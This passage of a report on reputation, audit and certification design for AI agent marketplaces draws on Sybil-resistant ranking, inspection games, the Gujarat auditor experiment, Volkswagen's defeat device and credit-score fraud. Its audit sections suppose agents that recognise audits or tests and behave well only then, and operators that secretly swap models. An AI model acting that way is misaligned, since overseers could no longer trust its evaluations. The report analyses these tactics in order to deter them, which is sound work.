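*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, proposes a different approach for file-sharing networks, where some participants (peers) were spreading fake files. EigenTrust gives each peer one public score, but the Cheng and Friedman theorem doesn't apply to it because it treats a few names specially.

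Each peer first rates the others by its good dealings with them minus its bad ones, and the software rescales these ratings to add up to 1. It then updates all the scores repeatedly until they settle:

new scores = (1 − β) × scores passed along the ratings + β × scores of the pre-trusted peers.

The method works like a walker moving from peer to peer. At each step, the walker jumps to a peer on a fixed pre-trusted list with probability β, and otherwise picks the next peer in proportion to the current peer's ratings. A peer's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If the walker jumped to any peer at random, an operator with 9,000 fakes in a network of 10,000 would receive 90% of the jumps. With the pre-trusted list, the operator receives none, and a ring of fakes that no honest peer has rated scores zero.

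Once an honest peer rates a member of the ring, the fakes can trap the walker by rating only each other. If β is 0.2, the walker stays for five steps on average before it jumps out. A ring that the walker enters on 2% of its steps therefore gets 10% of the total score, rather than the 2% it would get if each visit lasted one step. Adding more fakes doesn't raise the 10%, but the ring has still inflated its score, so Tang finds that EigenTrust protects neither value nor rank.

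The other weak point of EigenTrust is its list of pre-trusted peers. Tang objects that it is unclear where such peers would come from and how anyone could be sure that none was malicious. A small authority has to choose them, and a mistake in that choice directly affects every score. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust worked very well against three kinds of attack by malicious groups but poorly against one that combined two different kinds of malicious peers. Dividing up the work is attractive because, under the formula, a peer that behaves well collects honest ratings and can pass on the resulting score to a partner that cheats.

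### MeritRank and the limits of tolerance

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that Sybil attacks will bring some gain and try to limit it. They compare the score an attacker's fake identities collect with the score the attacker earned through real contributions, and call a rule Sybil-tolerant if this ratio stays below some constant however many fakes the attacker adds.

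Nasrulin and colleagues based this aim on a conjecture that no reputation system can be general (able to rate any kind of contribution), trustless (free of any party that everyone must trust) and fully resistant to Sybil attacks all at once. A central party that checks identities can rate any contribution, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs need no such party, but they work only for contributions a computer can verify, such as storage or completed payments. Feedback from other participants covers any work and needs no central party, but fake identities can give feedback too. They support the conjecture with these examples but don't prove it.

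MeritRank modifies existing rules, first by dividing each participant's feedback by the total that participant has given, so an attacker can't gain by giving its fakes enormous ratings. It also ends each random walk with probability α at every step. If α is 0.4, a walk that reaches the attacker continues to the first fake in a chain 60% of the time, to the second 36% of the time, and so on. These chances add up to at most 1.5, so under a hitting-time rule the fakes in even an endless chain have a combined score of at most 1.5 times the attacker's own.

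A further penalty applies when nearly all walks to a participant pass through one intermediary. This pattern is typical of fake identities connected through a single attacker, but also of an honest newcomer whose only client is well connected, so the penalty acts as another form of dues for newcomers.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested the rules on nearly three years of activity in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that its members govern online. The data covered 2,057 users. The simulated attacker started as one of the ten most reputable users and created as many as 50 fake identities. Shortening the walks and penalising single intermediaries both reduced the attacker's gain, but penalising single intermediaries distorted the honest scores less.

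Giving old feedback less weight made the attack more profitable, because the attacker could add new fakes every week and these counted more than older feedback. The attacks were scripted, so the test shows how the rules handle known attack patterns but can't rule out more effective ones.

Stronger guarantees may be possible. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system and proves it correct under extremely pessimistic assumptions. Christiano compares the usual designs to cryptography before it had a formal theory, and observes that many of these designs are safe only because their algorithms are secret or the stakes are low.

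### Why a long record can precede a large fraud

A bust-out doesn't require fake identities, so resistance to Sybil attacks doesn't prevent it. Whether it is profitable depends on the size of the next job compared with the future business that would be lost by cheating on it.

Suppose the invoice agent's usual job pays $5 and costs $4 to do, and after each job there is a 95% chance of another. The operator can expect 19 more jobs, worth $19 in profit. Now a client offers $400 for a job that would cost $320 to do properly. If the operator takes the money and delivers nothing, it saves $320 and loses $19.

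More generally, let x be the usual price, y the price of the job on offer, m the share of the price that is profit, and δ the chance of another job. If a cheat loses all future business, cheating pays when

(1 − m) × y > m × x × δ / (1 − δ).

With the figures above, honesty is the better choice only for jobs of up to $23.75.

The length of the record doesn't appear in this formula, because the operator keeps the $200 already earned from 200 honest jobs whatever happens next. A long record matters only through the future business and the larger offers it attracts, and the offers can grow much faster than the business. If 200 perfect five-dollar jobs lead to one offer of $400, y has grown eightyfold while the expected future business may hardly have changed. But an agent that regularly gets $400 jobs would lose many others of the same size by cheating on one.

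A cap on job size keeps y below the point where cheating is profitable. The cap should depend on how much business an agent can expect, which the number of past jobs predicts poorly. A cap of 4.75 times the largest job so far would match the $23.75 limit at first, but an operator could raise it past $400 in three steps by doing one honest job at each new size. Like a review threshold, the cap has to apply to the total value of an agent's open jobs, since 20 jobs at $23.75 put $475 at risk.

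The threat of lost business, like a deposit, deters fraud less when clients might miss it. If they detect poor work one time in four, the safe limit drops from $23.75 to about $6. The limit is close to zero for an agent with no record and a free name, because such an agent has nothing to lose. One answer is to make newcomers perform first. Friedman and Resnick describe how online traders of *Magic* playing cards required anyone without an established reputation to send their card first.

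Once an operator has decided to leave the market, δ is zero, so caps can't keep it honest and can only limit how much it can take. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players don't know when they will leave. They also cite work by Tadelis in which owners can privately sell their names when they leave, so a good record stays valuable to the end, but the buyer gets a record it didn't earn.

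Giving recent dealings more weight makes a score fall faster after a fraud, so an operator can cheat fewer clients before they notice. It doesn't protect the first victim, and in the MakerDAO simulation it made Sybil attacks more profitable. A market that faces both threats has to consider both when it decides how much weight to give old feedback.

### Bribes and real differences in quality

The cut bound reflects an attacker's costs only if the attacker pays for the links itself, but an attacker can also bribe honest clients. In the payment example, B has already paid P $30 independently of any attack. T's operator could pay B $1 to send T $30, then secretly refund the $30. T's score would rise by 30 at a cost of $1 plus fees. The bound still holds, because B now belongs on T's side of the boundary and its $30 link to P crosses it, but the attacker never paid for that link. A corrupt provider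 that refunds fake buyers would make manipulation just as cheap. How many honest participants would accept such an offer, and for how much, is an empirical question.

The theorems also do little to show whether the work was good. Friedman and Resnick assume that the public record correctly shows who cheated whom. They mention that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback in return. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat careless and dishonest feedback as a separate threat, alongside whitewashing and Sybil attacks. Clients who don't notice the invoice agent's errors will keep paying it, and its flow score will keep rising.

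Incentives also cannot make an incapable agent competent. Every player in Friedman and Resnick's model is able to cooperate, so the model only covers whether players choose to. Among real agents, a mediocre one with well-connected clients can outrank a better one without them, even if nobody has cheated. If an operator swaps the model behind an established name, the name's record may no longer reflect the current agent's skill.

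## Audits: deterrence theory and a field experiment

Clients miss some failures, so reputation scores and deposits are not reliable ways to catch an agent that does poor work. An auditor can read the logs and redo the job, but auditing every job would cost too much. The people who run a marketplace therefore need to know how few audits will make cheating unprofitable.

### How many audits it takes

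Let a be the share of jobs that auditors examine, d the chance that an audit of a dishonest job exposes it, L what the operator then loses, and G what it gains by cheating. An operator who cares only about money stays honest if

a × d × L > G.

L includes any fine, forfeited deposit or lost future business, and any part of the gain that the operator has to pay back.

Suppose the operator of the invoice agent can save $100 on a job by secretly using a cheaper model than it promised. An audit would expose the switch 60% of the time, and the operator would then lose $1,000. To make the switch unprofitable on average, auditors have to examine more than one in six jobs, since 100 / (0.6 × 1,000) = 1/6.

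Now suppose the operator can start afresh under a new name, so getting caught costs it only $50. Even if auditors examine every job, the expected loss is 0.6 × $50 = $30, against a gain of $100, so no audit rate is high enough to deter it. The marketplace would first have to raise L above $167, for instance with a deposit.

A low detection rate also weakens deterrence. If the agent usually recognises an audit and behaves well during it, d might fall to 0.1. With L at $1,000, even auditing every job would then only make the expected loss equal to G. False findings weaken deterrence too, because they punish honest operators. If auditors wrongly find fault with 5% of honest jobs, the condition becomes a × (d − 0.05) × L > G. The required audit rate rises only from 16.7% to 18.2%, but honest operators lose an average of about $9 per job to mistaken findings.

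### Announce the rate and hide the dates

Audits cost money, so a marketplace would rather not run them. Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines it as a game in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps to the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and to quickly detect any that still occur.

Suppose an audit costs $30 and has a 60% chance of catching a cheat, which is worth $500 to the marketplace. If the marketplace audits every job, operators behave, the audits find nothing, and the marketplace is tempted to stop. If it stops, operators cheat. In the only stable outcome, the marketplace audits one job in six at random, and operators cheat on a random 10% of jobs. At that rate, an audit's expected return equals its cost, since 0.1 × 0.6 × $500 = $30. A harsher penalty doesn't reduce cheating.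 If the penalty L doubles, the marketplace audits half as often and operators still cheat on 10% of jobs.

The marketplace does better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. If operators believe that the marketplace will audit one job in five, they expect to lose $120 by cheating and gain only $100, so they stop. The marketplace then spends $6 per job on audits that find almost nothing, and it will be tempted to skip them quietly. Publishing the number of audits each month would make the promise easier to check.

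Audit dates should stay secret, because an operator with a week's notice can put the promised model back before the auditor arrives, which brings d close to zero. Random dates can also become predictable if the number of audits is fixed. If a marketplace promises exactly one audit a year and holds it in February, the operator can cheat safely for the rest of the year. Deciding at random for each job, independently of the others, whether to audit it avoids this problem.

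### Auditing by trigger

Some jobs are more worth auditing than others. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed deals in which only one party knows the outcome unless somebody pays to verify it. Loans are the standard example. If a lender asked for a share of a firm's profits, the owner would always want to report low profits, and the lender would have to check every report. Under an ordinary loan, the owner owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only when the owner says the firm can't pay. An owner who can pay gains nothing by lying, because lying triggers an inspection. If 5% of borrowers default, the lender pays for inspections in 5% of cases.

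This works because the profitable lie is a rare claim. An agent marketplace has a few such claims, such as an operator's claim that a job failed through the client's fault and that it should get its deposit back. The marketplace can audit all of them. But the most common profitable lie is that the job went well, and operators say that about nearly every job, so auditing every such report would mean auditing almost everyone. The obvious alternative is to choose which reports to audit by the amount at stake.

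Suppose that 950 of 1,000 jobs pay $5, the other 50 pay $400, and a cheat can gain the whole price. With d at 0.6 and L at $1,000, deterrence requires auditing just over two-thirds of the $400 jobs but only one in 120 of the $5 jobs. At $30 each, these roughly 42 audits cost $1,260, compared with $30,000 for auditing every job. Unlike a fixed threshold, proportional rates also leave little reason to split a large job. An operator who cheats on five $80 jobs instead of one $400 job lowers its expected loss only from $400 to about $341.

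All of these calculations assume that auditors report what they find. An auditor who depends on the operator for its next contract may not.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Until the reforms described below, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

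Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The sample was all 473 plants that had to submit audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

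- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

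Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants in the old system. Their readings revealed how often auditors had been misreporting. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Many auditors apparently didn't measure and then shave the result, but simply wrote down a number a little below the limit:

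| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, although the 39% in the table suggests that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

Duflo and colleagues found that the audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. Higher income alone is also unlikely to have caused it, because a firm with extra income had it in both systems.

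Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it appears to have come from the plants that had been furthest over the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

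The deterrence condition helps explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits raised the chance of detection for every plant, but detection led to large losses only for the worst polluters.

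### What carries over from the experiment

The experiment chose the treated plants at random, so it gives strong evidence that the package worked. It gives much weaker evidence about the parts, because all the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central pay and back-checks together. When accuracy pay started a year later, reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, though some other change at the turn of the year could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

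The size of the fall in pollution is also uncertain. A few very dirty plants in the old system influence the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been among them. Two years is a short time for people to learn how to game a new system, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

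More inspections alone achieved much less. In a related study, which the researchers describe in a grant report on Grantome, inspecting plants more often improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. A marketplace with a fixed budget may do better to spend some of it on checking its auditors than to spend all of it on more audits.

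Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator has any discretion, and plants pay a fixed fee. Even an auditor paid by the party it examines can have little reason to please that party, as long as the party can't choose the auditor or vary the fee.

The design would be harder to apply to AI agents for at least two reasons. First, the colleges could repeat a measurement ten days later because a factory's chimney doesn't change much in that time. An agent may have a new model by then, and even an unchanged agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. A back-checker would need a preserved copy of the audited version and enough repeated runs to tell a false report from chance. Second, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, while an anonymous operator can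 leave with little to lose.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Honest auditors can still get the wrong answer if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

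Volkswagen's software could easily recognise the official emissions test because the test always followed the same procedure. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs closely matched the conditions of the federal procedure.

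Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had been comfortably within the limit on the standard laboratory test. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both as Volkswagens.

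The road test didn't prove that anyone had cheated. The third car also emitted about ten times the limit on mountain roads, though it was at or below the limit on the other routes. But the gap between road and laboratory results gave regulators a reason to investigate. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator (CARB), credits the independent tests with raising the questions that led to the discovery of the software.

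In the deterrence condition, a was high because no car could be sold without certification, but d was close to zero, so running the laboratory test twice as often would have changed nothing. The fix was a different kind of test, and it was cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's award at about $69,387. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

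For agents, the closest equivalent to the road test is a mystery client, who hires the agent through the normal channel for what looks like an ordinary job and privately grades the result. The auditor should vary the jobs, because agents can sometimes recognise tests from their content. A large gap between an agent's official test results and its results with mystery clients would justify a closer look, even if neither result alone proved cheating.

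### Certificates on sale for AI agents

Several firms now sell audits for the AIUC-1 certificate described earlier, including Schellman, Sensiba and the standards body BSI, which advertises its service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC, the company behind the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified vendors.

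AIUC also helps vendors prepare. Sigman says AIUC's team finds gaps in a vendor's controls, works with the vendor to close them and then runs the tests, before an auditor reviews the evidence. This probably makes the agents safer, but it also means that AIUC grades work it helped produce and that vendors know roughly when the test is coming.

The quarterly retests are much more frequent than most audits and should catch some post-approval changes. But Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, advises vendors in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) to treat each quarter's test as a deadline and find their failures privately beforehand. This is sensible for an honest vendor, but a dishonest one could use the same schedule to restore its best model for the test. Mindgard also notes that AIUC has published no procedure for handling a failed retest, so vendors can't tell how much they would lose by failing,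 and relying parties can't tell how quickly a certificate would be withdrawn.

Certificates are much more visible than the results behind them. When the audit-software company Fieldguide (2026) passed its audit, it issued a press release that named Schellman as the auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to ask the vendor for a certified agent's latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Asking the vendor is practical for a bank negotiating a large contract, but not for a program choosing between agents in a second or two.

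AIUC-1 has partial substitutes for some of the measures that worked in Gujarat. AIUC, not the auditor, tests the agent, so an auditor can't invent those results. Sensiba holds only provisional accreditation while it undergoes a witness audit, in which an assessor watches the auditor at work. This checks whether an auditor is competent, but auditors who know they are being watched have reason to be careful. Random back-checks would reveal more about how they work when nobody is watching. Vendors can choose their auditor, which is the clearest departure from the Gujarat design.

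The older ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI but doesn't test particular agents. Its certifiers do answer to outside accreditation bodies, and the rules for these certifiers cover impartiality and conflicts of interest (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006*, 2025).

Official schemes are at an early stage, and mostly concern AI developers or AI systems rather than individual agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* surveys several American schemes. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. A similar California bill failed. Licensing gives the state some power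 over verifiers, since it could withdraw their licences, but under these proposals developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier. A state that licenses a short list of verifiers could assign them by lottery at little extra cost.

### Do insurers want accurate audits?

AIUC answers the conflict-of-interest concern by saying that it loses money if certified agents cause harm. When the company launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to combine a standard, audits and insurance, with premiums that depend on how safe an agent is. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told The Star (*What if AI goes rogue?*, 2025) that the people to trust with pricing the risks are "those with skin in the game".

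The argument is strong for an insurer that pays the claims. Suppose it covers a $1 million loss, and a careless audit passes an agent whose yearly chance of causing that loss is 3% instead of 1%. The mistake costs the insurer an average of $20,000 a year, probably more than it saved on the audit. By contrast, a credit rating agency paid by a bond's issuer doesn't have to cover investors' losses when its rating is wrong.

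But AIUC may have much less at stake. According to Mindgard, it isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies and earns commission, while a partner company issues them and pays the claims. To take invented figures, a 15% commission on a $30,000 premium would earn AIUC $4,500 whether or not the agent was safe. AIUC would have more at stake if its commission depended partly on how many claims came in, which it may. The partner could also drop AIUC after heavy losses, but these might take years to appear, and AIUC would have collected its commissions in the meantime.

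The Institute for Law & AI proposes making liability insurance mandatory, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. A mandate would help because vendors facing a strict insurer can go without coverage when insurance is voluntary. Vendors could still shop for a cheap insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims.

Even an insurer with a lot of money to lose cares only about losses that lead to claims. If clients never notice the overcharges that the invoice agent misses, the insurer pays nothing and so has no financial reason to look for them. An insurer's incentive to audit is therefore strongest for large, visible failures such as data leaks, and weak for ordinary quality.

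Insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI losses rather than improving audits. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour if they can't accurately model a technology's risks. Many are declining the risk instead. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. An insurer that has excluded those losses no longer has a stake in whether an agent's audit was accurate.

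## The record of credit scoring and credit rating agencies

Lenders, like insurers, lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have long pooled records of how borrowers repaid earlier debts. In the United States, three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep these records. Software turns each record into a credit score, a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to fall behind on payments. Agencies such as Moody's and S&P rate bonds. A lender usually pays for a consumer's score, while the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. People have gamed credit scores and bond ratings in different ways.

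### What goes into a credit score

The best-known American credit score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850. The company that produces it publishes approximate weights but not the formula: about 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of loan types. Nearly all of this information comes from lenders. Borrowers can't submit their own records, so the direct way to build a good one is to persuade a lender to open an account and then make the payments on time, month after month.

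American law forbids lenders to report information they know to be wrong and requires bureaus to investigate when a consumer disputes an entry, but errors are still common. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) cites a government study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in their credit report and one in 20 had a serious one. A lender has money at risk on its own loan, but the accuracy of its report mostly benefits other lenders.

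### Renting a stranger's record

A cardholder can add an authorised user, who may spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's history usually appears on the authorised user's record too. Credit-repair firms used this to sell places on strangers' accounts with good histories, a practice called piggybacking. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, simulated the gain on a Federal Reserve score that runs from 0 to 100. People near the bottom of the scale gained about 7 to 10 points.

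Scoring companies couldn't ignore authorised users, because American rules require lenders to consider accounts that spouses share. Avery and colleagues explain that lenders reported all authorised users without saying which were spouses, so the scoring software had to treat them alike.

FICO announced in 2007 that its next formula would ignore all of these accounts. This would mainly have hurt people with a genuine claim to the history. In one survey, 61% of self-identified authorised users were women, often on a husband's card, according to the University of Illinois' *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap for Authorized User Accounts* (2007). FICO then changed course, saying it had found a way to reduce the effect of tampering while still counting spouses and other genuine users. It kept the method secret, as *Piggybacking to Boost FICO Scores* notes, so outsiders can't check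 how many rented places still work or how many spouses lose out.

In American Banker's *Crackdown on Piggybacking Creates Unintentional Woes*, a former FICO manager said that card companies could have asked authorised users how they were related to the cardholder. Users could have lied, but the card companies could have checked their answers, whereas FICO had to guess the relationship from the account data.

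### Invented borrowers and bust-outs

A synthetic identity combines real details, such as a stolen Social Security number, with an invented name and address. Fraudsters use it to apply for credit and make payments for months or years. Then, in the bust-out, they draw every credit line to its limit and vanish, as the Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* describes.

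Estimates of the cost vary more than tenfold. The Miami Herald cites industry estimates of $20 billion to $40 billion a year. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives $2.94 billion for American losses on unsecured credit in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020. These figures cover different kinds of fraud, and none counts bust-outs alone. Mitek's *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud* points out that the losses are hard to count partly because an invented borrower doesn't report a theft, so lenders often record the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

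TransUnion publishes a different measure, lenders' exposure to synthetic identities, which is the money at risk rather than the money lost. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data in Uncovering $3.3B Synthetic Identity Threat* (2025) reports exposure of $3.3 billion for the year ending 2024, and TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* reports $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026. TransUnion and Mitek both sell fraud detection, so both have a reason to make the problem look large.

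One defence is to check whether an applicant has the records that real people usually have. CyberInsider's *Synthetic identity fraud exposes US lenders to $3.3B in losses, TransUnion warns* reports that an identity without known relatives or vehicle records can be up to seven times more likely to be fraudulent. Lenders can use such gaps to decide whom to check further, but they are a poor reason to refuse anyone. If one applicant in 1,000 is synthetic, then even at seven times that rate, more than 99% of the flagged applicants are genuine, and many of them may be immigrants or young people.

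Lenders can also raise credit limits slowly and check what an applicant owes elsewhere. Suppose a fraudster opens five cards with limits of $500 each. If every lender doubles its limit each year without checking the others, the fraudster can take $20,000 after three years. If the lenders together cap the total at $5,000, the fraudster can take only that much. The cap depends on lenders reporting loans promptly, however, because a borrower can take several loans before the first appears on the record.

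### Erasing a true record

Credit washing is the removal of accurate negative entries from a credit report, often through false disputes. A consumer who claims identity theft can get a debt blocked from the report within four days, before anyone finishes investigating, according to PaymentsJournal's *As Credit Washing Surges, TransUnion Fights Back*. ProSight notes that the claim no longer requires a police report. Other disputes can succeed through delay. Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands* explains that a bureau must remove even an accurate entry if it can't respond within 30 to 45 days.

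TransUnion's *What is credit washing?* reports that bureaus hid nearly $10 billion of charge-offs (debts that a lender has written off as a loss) from credit reports in 2024. When people had removed bad entries through false claims of identity theft, 31% of the accounts they opened afterwards soon became charge-offs, compared with 6% for people with no hidden entries. The hidden entries evidently contained useful information.

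But false disputes explain only a small part of the $10 billion. Lenders start 97% of charge-off removals, for example to encourage a borrower to settle a debt, and TransUnion finds that these carry similar risk. This shows the weakness of relying on a party with a stake, since the lender recovers some of its money and the borrower gets a cleaner record, while the next lender bears the cost.

Credit bureaus keep the hidden data, and TransUnion now sells a score that uses signs of past removals to predict new charge-offs. PaymentsJournal says lenders can manually review the people the score flags. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has also made complaints harder to file. It now requires an identity check, a signed statement that the complaint is true, and a wait of at least 45 days after the original dispute, according to Frank on Fraud's *CFPB Cracks Down On Credit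 Washing As Complaints Soar*.

Each of these defences also burdens people with real errors on their records. *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (National Consumer Law Center, 2026) describes a Florida case in which the bureau and the lender refused to remove a victim's false debt even after the identity thief had pleaded guilty, and a court sided with them. Any dispute system needs a rule for claims that nobody can settle in time. Deleting the disputed entries will lead cheats to file more disputes, but victims will have to prove their innocence if the entries stay.

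### Why people change what a score measures

All these frauds exploit the gap between what a score measures and what the lender wants to know. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. In its example, a school admits children according to the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

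In the game, a scorer publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to everyone it accepts and −1 to everyone it rejects. A person whose true features are x can present different features y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y).

Being accepted is worth 2 more than being rejected, so people change their features whenever they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2. The scorer knows this and tries to classify people correctly by their original features.

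Suppose a loan is worth $50 to a borrower, and a phone lender notices that reliable borrowers send 200 texts a week while unreliable ones send 100. If the lender accepts anyone who sends 150, an unreliable borrower can qualify by sending 50 extra texts at a cent each. The lender could raise the cutoff to 5,100, so that qualifying would cost an unreliable borrower $50. But reliable borrowers would then have to spend $49 on pointless texts.

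Suppose the lender uses months of on-time payments instead. Reliable borrowers have 12, unreliable ones have 6, and each faked month costs $20. An unreliable borrower can afford to fake only 2 months, so a cutoff of 9 excludes all unreliable borrowers and costs reliable ones nothing. The feature that costs more to fake is better even if both features predict repayment equally well in the original data.

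Raising the cutoff for texts also fails if some people can send them for free. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is roughly the price of the new features minus the value of the old ones, as with books. For costs in general, they proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally optimal, which no small adjustment can improve. A marketplace can still find a useful rule, but it shouldn't expect a guarantee that the rule is the best one.

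The model treats every change as fake, which is too pessimistic for features such as on-time payment, because a borrower who starts paying on time only to raise a score does pay on time.

### The experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya had begun to grant small loans based on how people used their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a scoring rule could account for gaming in advance. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants based on the app's predictions of traits such as income or intelligence.

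In some weeks of the experiment, participants received a fixed payment, which let the researchers see their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by paying 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. This measured how easily people could change each behaviour. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to a reward as the number of people called during working hours. People near the top of the range of gaming ability found gaming about twice as easy as people near the bottom.

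The researchers then built two kinds of rule for each target. The ordinary rule used whichever features best predicted the target in normal behaviour. The adjusted rule also accounted for how people would respond to it. For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the adjusted rule deducted 0.107 cents. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to inflate.

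In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for meeting a target, such as using their phones like a high earner. Some participants saw the exact rule and a calculator, while others saw only the target and the reward. The table shows the typical error across all targets, measured as the gap between the payment under the rule and the payment that the person's real characteristics warranted.

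| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants didn't see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. When participants could see both rules, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

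Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the adjustment helped in the experiment, but it may help less elsewhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in an online appendix that they favoured targets for which the two rules differed substantially, and that such targets tend to be more sensitive to gaming. The predictions were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Participants had one week, with a few dollars at stake, so the experiment can't show what a professional fraudster would find in a year.

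### Secret formulas or published ones

The Kenyan results partly support secrecy. Participants who didn't see the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, and the ordinary rule, when kept secret, was more accurate than the adjusted rule was when published. A marketplace that could keep its formula secret forever would lose accuracy by publishing it.

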